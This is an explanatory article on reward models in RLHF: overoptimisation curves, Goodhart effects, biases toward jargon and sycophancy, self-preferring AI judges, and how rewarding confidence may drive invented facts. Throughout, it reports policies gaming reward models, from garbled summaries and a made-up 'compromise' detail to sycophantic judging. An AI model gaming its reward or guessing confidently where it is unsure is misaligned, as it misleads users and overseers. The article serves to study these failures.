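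Collecting comparisons of the policy's current outputs should help more. For the final reward models, the team added about 12,000 comparisons that involved newer policies, some of which had moved as far as 19 nats. The final policies moved 14 and 18 nats, so they stayed roughly within the range raters had covered. The policy that wrote the garbled summaries was far outside that range.

### Gibberish and false statements

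The reward model's scores for the garbled summaries did not match the judgment of the raters, who recognised them as bad, so anyone who read a few samples could discover the failure. A plausible falsehood is harder to catch, because the people who check the samples may miss it for the same reasons the original raters did.

Stiennon and colleagues note that the garbled summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts, but some of the summaries also seem to include an invented detail. At least six, on subjects as different as a fridge, a job search and old scars, mention that someone had tried a compromise. Some of the posts may have said so, but it is unlikely that all six did. The policy had probably learned that the phrase earned reward and added it whether or not the post mentioned a compromise. This is a small example of reward leading a model to make something up, though the sentences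 are too strange to mislead many readers.

Raters gave summaries from the properly tuned RLHF policies higher accuracy scores than summaries from the imitation models. The RLHF summaries also scored higher on coverage, coherence and overall quality, with the biggest gain in coverage. The instructions capped the accuracy score at 5 out of 7 for any summary that contained something the post did not support, however minor.

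These raters had the post in front of them, and it was at most 512 tokens long, so they could check every statement in a summary without knowing anything about the subject. People who judge chatbots often can't do this. The graph is therefore good evidence that a reward model becomes unreliable under strong optimisation, but weak evidence that RLHF makes chatbots invent facts. In the same project, ordinary training with raters who could check the facts led the model to invent fewer facts.

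### Exaggerated preferences in newer reward models

Developers can avoid gibberish by limiting how far training moves the policy from the original model. But even when it scores ordinary answers, a reward model can exaggerate a mild preference in its training data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested for this with five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy.

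Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that one feature became stronger while the rest changed as little as possible. They then had it rewrite the result to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions so that any general side effects of rewriting would not favour one of them. In an example of jargon, the plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the other says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with the rankings from four publicly available reward models.

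On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Some disagreement is inevitable, because a majority of three people is a noisy standard and the two versions in each pair had similar content. In the 2020 project, which used a different task, a single rater disagreed with a panel of other raters about 26% of the time.

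Noise in the human votes can't easily explain the direction of the errors. Averaged across the five features, the correlation between a response having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People slightly disliked the features when little else differed, but the reward model clearly favoured them. Random errors in the votes would weaken a correlation but would not normally reverse it.

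Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Answers with jargon may have won slightly more often because they were better in other ways, such as being more precise. A reward model can't directly distinguish a preference for jargon from a preference for something that tended to come with it.

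Even a weak association can have a large effect. If a reward model adds a small amount to the score for jargon, the answer with jargon will score higher whenever two answers are otherwise equal. Training can then magnify the difference. A preference of 54.4% corresponds to a gap of about 0.18 points in the Bradley-Terry model. With β at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their main policies, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of choosing the answer with jargon by about 34.

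In these controlled pairs, the reward models favoured jargon much more often than people did, so a chatbot could learn to use it even if raters didn't want it. Critics of RLHF usually blame raters for being impressed by an expert tone, but chatbots can also learn to sound authoritative from the reward model's bias toward jargon.

The reward models did not exaggerate every human preference. On lists, they disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of pairs. They chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, or slightly less often, though not always on the same pairs.

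Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases by adding training examples in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement over lists and sycophancy rose slightly because the correction pushed the models too far the other way. The models' average score on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, hardly changed, which suggests that the test is unlikely to reveal such biases.

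### What benchmarks can predict

Benchmarks for reward models usually contain answers that someone has already sorted into good and bad. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder than in the original RewardBench by including three bad answers for every good one, which lowered the success rate of guessing from 50% to 25%. It also used mostly new questions from real users. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and the best averaged 84.1%.

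One part of the benchmark tests whether reward models can detect hallucinations and other factual errors. The best overall model picked the accurate answer 84.6% of the time, and the highest factuality score among the leading models was 87.2%. So every leading model gave a false answer the highest score in at least one case in eight. The error rate on ordinary chatbot answers could be higher or lower, because Malik and colleagues instructed models to write some of the false answers. They also kept an answer only if two AI judges agreed on whether it was accurate, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

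A reward model that predicts raters better may be worse at recognising accuracy. Gooding and Mansoor also compared their reward models' scores with experts' judgements of news summaries. The model that predicted raters best was trained on a mixture of contested and clear pairs. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the experts' judgements of factual consistency, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on the pairs with the most agreement. The model trained on the mixture did better on coherence and relevance. Raters may agree most when one summary has an obvious factual error, in which case those pairs would teach a reward model more about facts.

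Developers mainly want to know whether a reward model will train a good chatbot, and benchmark scores have been a poor guide to that. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores had come to correlate with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their newer benchmark matched best-of-n results more closely and were a useful but less decisive guide to results after reinforcement learning. They also found that a reward model should come from the same family of language models as the policy it trains, because results could otherwise be much worse, however high its benchmark score.

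*R-Align* (2026) suggests that the problem remains. It examined reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. The models' accuracy on three benchmarks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the policies they were used to train. On one benchmark, nearly all the reward models scored between 73% and 76%, so accuracy barely distinguished them. A stricter measure, which discounted correct choices that rested on bad reasoning, correlated at 0.95 with policy quality on that benchmark. The comparison included reward models that the researchers had designed with reasoning quality in mind, so the measure still needs testing on reward models from other teams.

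*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict what an individual user wants. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with a ranking of the same models by results after reinforcement learning. That is low, though higher than the correlations of 0.03 and 0.14 for the two alternatives it tested.

Training searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, and a test on a fixed set of answers can't reproduce that search. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test with such a search. Three kinds of reward model, trained on the same data, each picked the best of up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The standard Bradley-Terry model gave its picks the highest scores of the three, but a separate reward model used as the gold standard gave those picks the lowest scores. No people judged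 the answers, so this gold standard may have had its own biases.

### AI models as judges

Developers can ask a general-purpose chatbot which of two answers is better instead of training a reward model on human comparisons. Such judges are cheap and can explain their choices, but they have other biases. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same rewritten answers, the chatbots chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time. A chatbot trained on these judges' choices could become more sycophantic than one trained on human comparisons.

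AI judges also tend to favour their own answers. This is hard to measure, because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compared how a judge ranked its own answer to a medical question with how outside judges ranked it. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, including models whose answers rarely came first.

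Hiding who wrote each answer seems to do little to reduce the judges' bias toward their own answers. When the researchers told the judges which model had written each answer, the bias fell by about 8%. The judges may be responding to familiar style or content, which hiding the name doesn't remove. They were about as generous to answers from other models in their family as to their own, so using a related model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. This creates a difficulty for developers, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models work best when they come from the same family as the policy.

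Some of a model's apparent favouritism towards its own answers may be error. A model that gets a maths problem wrong is likely to misjudge other answers to that problem, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by using similarly capable models as a baseline. On a set of maths problems, this reduced the measured self-preference by an average of 99%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a clear self-preference remained in most of the 11 models.

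Biased judges and mistaken judges have a similar effect on a chatbot in training, because both reward wrong answers. A developer can reduce favouritism by using judges from several companies, but needs a more capable judge to reduce mistakes. Greater capability does not seem to reduce favouritism. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less biased towards their own answers and could be more biased, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

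## How much optimisation a reward model can bear

In the 2020 summarisation project, people liked a policy's summaries more after light training against a reward model and less after heavy training. *Overoptimisation* is the later stage of training, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. To predict when it begins, researchers need gold rewards for many policies, reward models and amounts of training, which would be very expensive to collect from human judges.

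Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a model in place of human judges. They treated the scores from the InstructGPT project's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the winner. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, and optimised policies against each proxy. The gold model could score the results at every stage. On their scale, the reference policy averages 0, and the unit is the standard deviation of the gold scores.

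### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gold reward first rose and then fell, along a curve that depended on the method of optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, these formulas fitted the results well:

Best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The gains are bigger when a is larger and fade sooner when b is larger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails at very short distances, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

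Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b, where the gold reward is a²/4b. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b times d. The table gives an example with invented constants, using a = 1 in both cases.

| | Best-of-n, b = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, b = 0.4 |
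|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 25 nats | 148 nats |

In this example, best-of-n reaches its peak with about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, where the peak falls depends heavily on b. If b drops from 0.4 to 0.35, the peak moves from 20 nats to 41, and the gold reward there rises by a quarter. A developer can't find the peak from the proxy reward, which keeps rising, and would need gold rewards to estimate a and b.

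Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be wrong for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Besides a rise followed by a fall, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possible results for best-of-n and similar methods: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

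### What changes the peak

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was about the same for reward models of every size, but the coefficient b fell smoothly with size, so the peak came later and was higher.

More comparisons also helped, though no simple formula described how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

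Gao and colleagues expected a larger policy to exploit a reward model's flaws sooner. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with.

Two policy sizes are weak evidence, and a later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges and a larger model as the gold standard. With judges that reasoned in writing before choosing, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked after about 130 training steps and one with 4 billion after about 320. Two smaller policies peaked near the end of training. However, these figures are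 training steps rather than KL divergences, so the largest policy may simply have moved further with each step.

Raychev and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge could be worse to train against. Training against a judge that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of a fixed set of stories produced a better policy than training against a later version of the same judge that agreed on 82.3%.

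Gao and colleagues found that changing the strength of the KL penalty did not change the gold reward the policy earned at a given distance from the reference policy. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to the reference policy, much as stopping the training early would have done. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A strong penalty can also keep a policy from improving as much as it could. When Raychev and colleagues lowered the penalty's strength, β, from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's best gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo points.

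### Why noise alone does not explain the decline

The simplest description of an imperfect reward model is that its score equals the gold reward plus random noise. The answers with the highest scores are then partly good and partly lucky. Gao and colleagues call the resulting disappointment *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law. If the gold reward and the noise are independent, follow normal distributions and average 0, then

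expected gold reward = proxy reward × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The formula follows from a standard result for normal distributions: the best prediction of one quantity from another is the second quantity times their covariance divided by its variance. Since the noise is independent of the gold reward, the covariance of gold and proxy is just Var(gold).

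If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2, and an answer with a proxy reward of 6 has an expected gold reward of 3. The expected gold reward rises only half as much as the proxy reward, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues proved that almost the same formula holds for non-normal noise that stays within a narrow range. Noise of this kind can shrink the gains from optimisation but never reverse them, so the fall in gold reward must have another cause.

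Gao and colleagues think that b mostly reflects *extremal Goodhart*, in which a pattern that holds for ordinary answers breaks down for extreme ones. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy may then write answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. They think that noise explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy from the start. Their experiments don't separate the two causes, so this remains an interpretation.

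### When very large errors are not rare enough

Normally distributed noise almost never produces a huge error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size increases. They proved that if errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy.

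For example, suppose the chance that the reference policy's answer scores above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 10 or more at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Giving an answer that scores above a million once in 100,000 answers also raises the average by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all the policy's answers are the same as before, so they are no better. A KL penalty can't prevent this because the divergence is close to zero.

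Real reward models don't seem to behave this way. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, meaning that extreme values were rare. They also searched for strings with exceptionally high scores. Producing the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have moved the chatbot about 13 nats from the original model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search every string, and they note that OpenAI's reward models may differ from the open ones.

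Light-tailed errors should be harmless if they are independent of the gold reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty then raises the gold reward without limit, provided the gold reward has no upper bound. They therefore suspect that the errors behind Gao and colleagues' results were not independent of the gold reward.

Such errors can do harm even if they average zero at every level of quality. In an example based on one of theirs, gold rewards follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy correctly scores answers with gold rewards above 1 or below −1, but adds random errors with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of all the others. The expected gold reward is 0.88 for an answer with a proxy reward of 2, 0.45 for a proxy reward of 3 and 0.29 for a proxy reward of 4. Excellent answers are so rare that a very high score nearly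 always belongs to an ordinary answer that the proxy has overrated.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

If lucky errors are the problem, one remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data. They tried averaging the five scores, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average:

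cautious reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose all five models score an honest answer 1.5, while four score a strange answer 1 and the fifth scores it 6. The strange answer has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. But its lowest score is 1, and with λ at 0.5 its cautious reward is 0, because its scores have a variance of 4. Both pessimistic rules therefore select the honest answer.

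Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the pessimistic rules prevented overoptimisation. Ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% when the researchers had randomly reversed a quarter of the training labels. Plain averaging still led to overoptimisation with the reversed labels.

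In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold reward.

Ensembles work less well when their members make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because some errors appeared in every member. Reward models built from separately pretrained language models made better ensembles than those that differed only in their later training. But if most raters favour confident guesses, every member will learn to score those guesses highly, and there will be no disagreement to penalise.

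Researchers can also lower a single reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network's prediction error is larger for unusual answers, so they subtracted it from the reward. They judged the results by whether the answers were correct, rather than by another model's score.

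The table shows the percentage of correct answers under best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, a mixture of reasoning tasks. The network trained only on answers to GSM8K problems.

| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
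| Caution alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But choosing the most typical answer, without using the reward model's score, did almost as well there and better on BigBench-Hard. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding strange answers, and little from using the reward better. Avoiding strange answers is unlikely to help with common misconceptions, since an answer that repeats one may look typical.

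Pessimism also has theoretical support. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a pessimistic way of choosing among n answers does not get worse as n grows. Yu and colleagues consider that method too conservative in practice because it penalises unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them.

### Training without a separate reward model

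Direct preference optimisation can lead to overoptimisation even though it fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using direct preference optimisation and two related methods, with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

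Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With weaker penalties, the largest model usually did best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The decline was worst for the smallest model and mildest under IPO, a method that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a curve of the same shape as their best-of-n formula fitted about equally well. The rise and fall in win rates seems to hold more generally than either exact formula.

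Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to answers that the comparisons don't cover. Suppose one rater prefers answer A to answer B, and another prefers B to A. The training loss is lowest when the policy treats A and B alike. A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, but so does a policy that always answers C, which no rater has seen. The comparisons contain no information about C's quality. In a small artificial test, all three methods shifted probability to unseen answers and away from both answers in the training pair, including the preferred one.

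### How much more data would help

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but did not find a rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. The three MIT researchers argue that the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows.

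The formula comes from a simple model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of N draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. A policy with a budget of K nats can be about as selective as picking the best of exp(K) answers. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, which is too few to identify an outstanding answer among many more than that, so the lower of these two limits determines the gain.

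If the data are the limit, the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 10,000 to 100,000 raises its logarithm from 9.2 to 11.5, which increases the gain by about 12%. Another tenfold increase would add less than 10%. A developer would need 10¹⁶ comparisons to double the gain available from 10,000.

These figures assume that every comparison is relevant to every prompt. The full version of the law multiplies M by the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. If that share is 1%, the same tenfold increase raises the gain by about 22%.

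Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward. Log M alone explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The square root had a clearer advantage with larger proxies and noise-free labels. Formulas that used M or its square root without the logarithm fitted much worse. The evidence is therefore stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for this exact formula.

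The law also suggests how far to optimise. A KL budget much smaller than log M leaves information in the comparisons unused, while a much larger one risks overoptimisation without further gain. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, but involved no policy training or human preferences.

### Collecting fresh comparisons during training

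Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that developers choose which pairs of answers to compare without knowing which answers will turn out well. Developers can instead pause training, collect comparisons of the policy's current answers and fit a new reward model.

Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula for reinforcement learning implies if a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold reward is

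k × (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d) + b d log k

The last term is the benefit of the fresh comparisons. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, as in the earlier example, a policy that moves 148 nats in one stage ends up with no gain. With two stages it would gain about 3.4, and with four about 6.8. The gains for two and four stages are surely overestimates. As the policy improves, its answers become harder to tell apart, so a new reward model probably can't offer the same gains as the first.

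In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small policy over four rounds, with fresh comparisons in each round from a gold model instead of human raters. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its initial level once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed above that level even at large distances. The improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

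Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from the reference policy each round also helped. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold reward in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero.

New human comparisons should work better against gibberish than against convincing falsehoods. If raters miss the same falsehood in every round, each new reward model will learn the mistake from more examples.

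### A model as the gold standard

Most of these experiments use a model's scores as the gold reward, so the simulated rater is right by definition. They measure the gap between a rater's choices and the reward model's scores but can't show how far a rater's choices are from the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work. Coste and colleagues made their simulated rater less reliable by reversing labels at random, but real raters often err in the same direction.

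In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the gold model scored a wrong answer above the correct one. The prompt was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n selected "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it selected a description of a tornado, which had a gold reward of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it selected an answer about a pothole, described as a "structural vulnerability", which had a gold reward of 0.55.

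Different gold models may also give conflicting results. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the gold model usually rated policies higher when they were trained with judges that gave only a verdict than with judges that reasoned first. In two comparisons, its ratings implied that the verdict-only policy would win about 68% and 82% of the time, but a different language model chose that policy's stories in 17 of 40 and 25 of 40 cases, respectively. In the first comparison, 94% of the verdict-only policy's top-rated outputs began with the same line, a repetition that a judge seeing one pair at a time has little chance of noticing.

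Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by checking answers against an answer key. Their results show that choosing the highest-scoring answer can make a chatbot less accurate, at least on maths and reasoning problems. But the fall in accuracy from 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K could come from either gap or both.

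## How rewarding confidence could produce invented facts

Critics of RLHF usually worry less about gibberish from extreme optimisation than about confident guesses. Their argument has four premises:

1. The chatbot is often unsure of the answer.
2. Raters often can't check what it says.
3. Raters who can't check prefer a confident answer to an *abstention*, which is an answer such as "I don't know".
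4. Training makes the preferred kind of answer more common.

If all four hold, the chatbot will guess more often when it should abstain, and some of the guesses will be false. This conclusion also rests on the unstated assumption that the chatbot abstained fairly often before reward training. If it always guessed, training can only change which guesses it makes.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the premises combine. Suppose that a confident answer beats "I don't know" 90% of the time, unless the rater catches it as false, in which case it wins only 10% of the time. The answer is true with probability p, and raters catch a false answer with probability c. The chance that a rater sees a false answer and catches it is then (1 − p)c, so

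P(confident answer wins) = 0.9 × (1 − (1 − p)c) + 0.1 × (1 − p)c = 0.9 − 0.8(1 − p)c

If the chatbot's guesses are right 30% of the time and raters catch 20% of the false ones, a guess beats an abstention in 86% of comparisons. A 20% catch rate is plausible, since individual readers in Cecil and Freedman's medical study caught about that share of the confirmed errors. Abstention wins more than half the time only if (1 − p)c is above 0.5, where p is the share of guesses that are right and c is the share of false guesses that raters catch. With p at 0.3, raters would have to catch more than 71% of false guesses.

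Optimisation then amplifies the preference for guessing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a guess beats an abstention 79% of the time, its reward is 1.3 points higher. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(1.3/0.5), or about 14. A chatbot that used to guess and abstain equally often now guesses 93% of the time. Its false answers rise from 35% of all responses to 65%, and its correct answers rise from 15% to 28%.

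The table shows how often the chatbot would guess after training if raters caught more or fewer of the false answers.

| False answers that raters catch | Guess wins, p = 0.3 | Guesses after training, p = 0.3 | Guesses after training, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| 20% | 79% | 93% | 96% |
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 89% |
| 80% | 45% | 40% | 77% |
| 100% | 34% | 21% | 66% |

Moderately good checking is not enough to discourage guessing. When the chatbot is right 60% of the time, even perfect checking favours guessing over abstaining. People may want a guess in a pub quiz, but not when they ask a pharmacist about medication. With the example's 90% and 10%, a false answer is exactly as bad as a true one is good. Raters who thought false answers were more harmful than that would favour abstention more.

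The example also assumes that the reward model gives every confident guess the same score. If it could identify the questions on which guesses tend to be wrong, it could score abstention higher on those and guessing higher on the rest. But it could learn to do this only if raters caught the errors often enough.

It is uncertain how strongly raters dislike abstentions. Refusals lowered ratings more than any other fault in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, which fits a strong preference for some answer. A chatbot can also give its best guess and say that it is unsure, and the penalty for that seems to be much smaller. Zhou and colleagues found that hedged answers won 8% or 9% less often than unhedged ones. If raters preferred an unhedged guess by 54 to 46, training with β at 0.5 would raise the share of unhedged guesses from 50% to 58%, but training with β at 0.05 would raise it to 96%.

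### Whether guessing can sustain itself

In the worked example, better checking steadily reduces guessing. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, argue that hallucination can be harder to reduce than this. They use a theory from economics about agents whose picture of the world is too simple to be correct. For example, an agent's picture might treat approval and accuracy as the same thing. The agent adopts whichever version of its picture best fits the results of its own actions, and then acts on it. A behaviour is stable if the evidence it generates supports the beliefs that led to it.

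Something similar could happen when developers collect comparisons in several rounds. If a chatbot has stopped saying "I don't know," raters have no such answers to judge, so the new comparisons contain nothing to correct a reward model that undervalues them.

Xu and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour depends on the agent's built-in assumptions and does not improve smoothly as the reward for it increases. They report that experiments on six families of models fit this prediction. But the theory is closer to an analogy for RLHF than an account of it, because PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely without requiring the chatbot to hold any beliefs about why they score well. Developers can also break the cycle by writing some abstentions themselves and adding them to the comparisons.

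### What happened to InstructGPT

People often say that RLHF made InstructGPT hallucinate more. The figures behind this claim come from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which announced the models in January 2022. Raters recorded whether each model made something up in tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should use only the text supplied. The rate was 41.4% for the pretrained GPT-3, 7.8% for the model trained only on demonstrations, and 17.2% for InstructGPT.

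The popular claim is therefore right when the comparison is with the model trained on demonstrations, but not with GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues give slightly different figures in their paper, 21% for the RLHF models and 41% for GPT-3. The difference may be because they trained some RLHF models with extra pretraining text mixed in and some without.

Even the rise from 7.8% to 17.2% doesn't show the effect of reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning started from different models than the one that scored 7.8%. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 7.8% model on the demonstrations 16 times. They trained the models that went on to RLHF on the demonstrations only twice, and mixed in 10% pretraining text. Those models may already have made things up at a rate above 7.8% before reinforcement learning began.

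Length may account for some of the gap too. The contractors' demonstrations averaged only 38 tokens, so a model trained to imitate them probably gave short answers. If InstructGPT's answers contained 2.3 times as many statements, each with the same chance of being made up, the share of answers with at least one invention would rise from 7.8% to about 17%.

These tasks are also a poor test of the argument about uncheckable facts, because raters had the source text. Raters in the 2020 summarisation project had it too, and RLHF improved accuracy there. The InstructGPT contractors may have noticed some inventions and let them pass, because their instructions for labelling training data put helpfulness first.

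TruthfulQA comes closer to testing general knowledge. Its 817 questions invite answers that repeat popular misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues scored each answer for whether it was true and whether it was also informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The table gives results for the largest models, with and without an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

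| Model | Instruction to abstain if unsure | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | No | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| Demonstrations only | No | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| InstructGPT | No | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-3 | Yes | 22.6% | 34.4% | 43.0% |
| Demonstrations only | Yes | 25.7% | 40.8% | 33.5% |
| InstructGPT | Yes | 49.4% | 32.1% | 18.5% |

Without the instruction, InstructGPT gave hardly any uninformative answers, while the model trained on demonstrations gave many, as critics of RLHF would predict. InstructGPT also gave far fewer false answers, though those critics would predict more. It could still abstain when told to, and did so on about a third of the questions.

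Specially trained models did this scoring, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The smallest InstructGPT model also did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The questions are about well-known myths, which a rater can usually look up, and a model that repeats a myth has probably read it many times. The results are weaker evidence about obscure facts, on which the chatbot has little information and raters are less likely to check.

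InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what the model knows. If so, instructions can reverse raters' preference for confidence.

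### Lost calibration

A chatbot can express uncertainty only if it has internal information that distinguishes good guesses from bad ones. Pretrained models seem to have this information, at least for multiple-choice questions. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that, for example, answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, measured calibration on part of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points afterwards.

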